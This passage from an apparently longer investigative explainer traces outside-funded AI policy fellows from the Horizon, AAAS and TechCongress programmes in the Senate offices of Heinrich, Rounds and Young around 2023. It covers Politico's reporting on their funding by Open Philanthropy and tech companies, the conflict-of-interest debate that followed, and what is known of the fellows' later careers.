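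Josh Vlasto worked for Schumer years before the forums. He now helps run Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but can't give it to candidates. They report their fundraising and spending to the Federal Election Commission, so a search of lobbying disclosures would not normally find Vlasto's work for the group.

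## What fellowship records show about outside-funded AI advisers

Some of the people who advised the Working Group's offices on AI in 2023 were not on the Senate payroll. Politico found five fellows with outside funding in the offices of Heinrich, Rounds and Young, but did not name them. Other sources connect fellows to those offices, but only Joel Burke, who worked on AI for Rounds, has a published record of later jobs. He went to a think tank and by May 2026 was leading AI work for a senator.

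### How a fellowship works

The non-profit that pays a fellow also chooses among the applicants, but the congressional office decides whether to take the fellow and directs the work. The three relevant programmes are the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), and TechCongress, which a former House aide founded in 2015.

Horizon trains its fellows and then helps them find a placement, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. Fellows stay for up to two years, and the host directs their work (Horizon Institute for Public Service, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*). Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertises a base salary of $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. AAAS placements are shorter. Guenevere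 Chen, an engineering professor whom Wood (2025) profiled, held one from September 2025 to the end of August 2026.

Fellows can be hired very quickly. Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist who had worked on Mars rovers for NASA, had an AAAS panel interview on 15 August 2023 and a job offer three days later. By the end of the month she was on a flight to Washington. Wagstaff (2026), in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, counts 36 AAAS congressional fellows for about 90 openings. Offices want more fellows than the programme can supply, probably because someone else pays their salaries.

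### Politico's two investigations

Brendan Bordelon of Politico published the first investigation in October 2023, a month after the opening forum. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provided most of Open Philanthropy's money.

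Open Philanthropy is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. Many of its followers worry that advanced AI could kill everyone. Critics in Bordelon's reporting feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to that danger and away from present harms such as biased systems and misinformation.

The second investigation, in December, concerned funding from tech companies. In *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, Bordelon (2023) described a new "rapid response cohort" of six AI fellows from AAAS. Two worked for Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows. The others worked for the Senate Banking Committee and Senators Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly.

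Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied roughly 35% of the cohort's funding, enough to cover about two of the six fellows. The companies paid into a shared fund and did not sponsor particular people. Foundations, non-profits and individual donors gave the rest, including $150,000 from Horizon, so the two programmes' funding overlapped.

The idea for the cohort came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised the company's chief executive and was also a strategic adviser to OpenAI. He pitched it to Sudip Parikh, the head of AAAS, over dinner in July 2023. Mundie argued that the next regular class would not start until September 2024, so Congress would have no specialists from the programme while it decided what to do about AI. He then asked friends at the companies for money. AAAS added the six fellows within a few weeks.

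### Is outside funding a conflict of interest?

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, compared the AAAS cohort's funding to banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee. He told Bordelon that fellows should not draft bills or brief lawmakers on subjects where their funders stand to gain.

AAAS replied that the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where each one went. Google, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI also said they had played no part in selecting, training or placing fellows. Mundie said he had acted on his own initiative, and OpenAI agreed that he had not acted for the company.

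These replies fairly answer the suspicion that a company planted its own person in a Senate office. They don't fully answer Stretton, because Mundie had influenced the programme before AAAS chose anyone. He proposed that the fellows specialise in AI and go to the offices leading on AI legislation. AAAS rarely runs fellowships on a single issue, and its main programme gets most of its money from the federal government, foundations and non-profits. Google and OpenAI had never given it a grant before.

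The case against Horizon is more complicated because its main funder was a philanthropist with a cause. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their views on long-term AI risk, or direct fellows to particular offices. But Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 saying that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The document also said that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect any particular worldview. The document shows that the founders were interested in people with those concerns, at least at the start, but not that fellows had to share them.

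Open Philanthropy and Moskovitz also had commercial ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of its officers sat on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and said any returns would go back into philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and gave it no shares, and that the officer had no financial interest in Anthropic.

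Much of the argument was about whether companies should need a government licence to build advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who attended the first forum, thought licensing would entrench the few companies able to get a licence. Levine thought rules aimed at the most powerful systems would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller firms. Either could be right, depending on where a law set the threshold. The senators' roadmap stopped well short of a licensing law and left testing rules to committees.

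About two years later, Horizon was still giving much the same answer. It told the Washington Examiner, for the article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, that its donors and fellows "span the ideological spectrum" and that hosts direct the fellows' work. The Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A source close to the institute said some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism. These details make it harder to see the fellows as a bloc, but they provide little information about the individuals who worked for the Working Group in 2023.

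Several people in the dispute blamed Congress for not paying for its own experts. A Wyden aide called congressional offices "woefully underfunded and understaffed" and said more money for permanent staff would reduce the need for fellows. Zwetsloot said he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows come from. Bordelon had needed documents and interviews to find out who was paying the fellows.

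### Did fellows work on the forums or the roadmap?

The best evidence that any fellow took part in the forums is a set of photographs from inside the September session. Bordelon reported in an October investigation that they show at least two Horizon AI fellows, one from Heinrich's office and one from Rounds's. But the group had invited Senate staff to listen, so the fellows' presence doesn't show that they chose the guests or wrote the questions.

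The AAAS fellows joined their Senate offices in October, too late to have helped with the first forum while working there, but they could have worked on later ones. They and the Horizon fellows could also have contributed to the roadmap, which came out the following May, but no published source credits any of them with a passage.

Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator's Horizon fellow always worked under senior aides and legislative staff. That suggests others in the office also handled AI, so naming the fellow would not fill the gap in the list of core staff. Young's spokesperson said the senator's fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking" and focused on a biotechnology commission Young served on. Rounds's office did not answer.

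Fellows can do substantial legislative work. Wagstaff, a fellow from the partly industry-funded cohort, advised Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024. She describes drawing up ideas for bills, asking the senator which to pursue and developing them with colleagues. One became the Consumers LEARN AI Act, a plan for a national campaign to teach people what AI can and can't do. Kelly, who was not in the Working Group, introduced it in July 2024 with Rounds, who was. This was two months after the roadmap. The fellows in Heinrich's and Rounds's offices may have had similar jobs, but that is an inference from how offices normally use people, since it would be odd to recruit AI specialists and keep them away from the office's main AI project.

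### Where the fellows went

Burke's career is the easiest to trace. The Federation of American Scientists describes him as a former AI fellow for Rounds who helped the office with AI, technology and security. He had previously worked for Estonia's digital residency programme and for Tribe AI, a consultancy. After leaving Rounds's office, he became a research fellow at fp21, a think tank that promotes better use of evidence in American foreign policy, according to FedScoop's *Joel Burke*. That biography is undated, but the article listed with it has a photograph from October 2024, so he was probably at fp21 around the end of that year.

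By May 2026 Burke was leading the AI portfolio for "a senior Senator on the Armed Services Committee", according to a biography from Research!America (2026), a group that campaigns for medical research. He may have returned to Rounds, who sits on that committee, but so do more than twenty other senators. Rounds is South Dakota's junior senator, though "senior" may only mean long-serving. It is also unclear from the biography whether Burke is on the senator's payroll.

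It isn't clear who funded Burke's time with Rounds or exactly when it was. TechCongress' *Joel Burke* places him with a House Republican, August Pfluger, so that fellowship doesn't account for his time in the Senate. He was not among the six AAAS fellows either. He could be the Horizon fellow in the photographs, but no source identifies him as that fellow.

Max Katz may have been Heinrich's Horizon fellow. Open Philanthropy listed him in the 2022 class of the programme that became Horizon, working for Heinrich on technology and energy. He also supported the Senate AI Caucus, which is separate from the Working Group. He came from Nvidia, where he helped the Energy Department use its supercomputers. A two-year placement would have covered the forums and possibly the roadmap, but a one-year placement would have ended before the first forum. Searches found no later post for him.

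No later position turned up for Duncan Wright, Young's AAAS fellow, either. He was not in the rapid response cohort, which had no members in Young's office.

Wagstaff names all six members of that cohort but gives an office only for herself. The fellows with Heinrich and Rounds must therefore be two of the other five: Serena Booth, Eoghan Stafford, Soribel Feliz, Rebecca Voglewede and Cynthia Bailey. Three of these five worked elsewhere, so a list of all five's next jobs would include people from outside those two offices. Wagstaff is now special adviser on AI at Oregon State University, where she had held a post since 2019.

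| Office | Fellowship in 2023 | Who held it | Next published post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinrich | Horizon, AI | Possibly Max Katz | None found for Katz |
| Heinrich | AAAS rapid response | One of five people | Cannot be traced |
| Rounds | Horizon, AI | Possibly Joel Burke | For Burke: fp21, then AI lead for an unnamed senator |
| Rounds | AAAS rapid response | One of the same five | Cannot be traced |
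| Young | Horizon, biosecurity | Name unknown | Cannot be traced |
| Young | AAAS | Duncan Wright | None found |

Schumer's office is missing from the table because neither investigation reported a fellow there. Rounds has continued to take fellows. Connor Sandagata worked on AI and science policy for him in 2025, according to TechCongress' *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows*, and TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists Kent Keil in the office for 2026. Both arrived after the roadmap, so their later careers won't show where the staff behind it went.

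### Why programme-wide figures don't fill the gaps

Horizon says more than 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy and government roles, a figure that appears in Binghamton University's 2026 advertisement. An earlier Horizon recruitment notice gave a figure of 100%, but that included alumni in graduate study. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an undated assessment for donors, also reported that every fellow who had finished was still in policy or public service, but said it was too early to judge the programme's effect on careers.

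These numbers are weaker evidence against a revolving door than they seem, because "policy" covers think tanks and might cover the policy team at an AI company. Horizon also uses the figure to attract applicants, so it has little reason to define the word strictly.

TechCongress founder Travis Moore told Bordelon in 2023 that two-thirds of the program's fellows would like to stay in Congress, but just under a third are able to. He blamed tight budgets. Some fellows do get hired, including a Horizon AI fellow who joined the Senate Commerce Committee full time.

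Neither figure is strong evidence about six posts in three offices. Even if each of the three Horizon fellows had a 90% chance of staying in policy, there would be about a 27% chance that at least one had left, and no way to tell which. The senators leading on AI may also have attracted fellows with better job prospects than most, both in government and at AI companies.

While Burke was at fp21, he would have counted as having stayed under a definition that covered all policy work, but not under one limited to Congress. By May 2026 he was back in the Senate.
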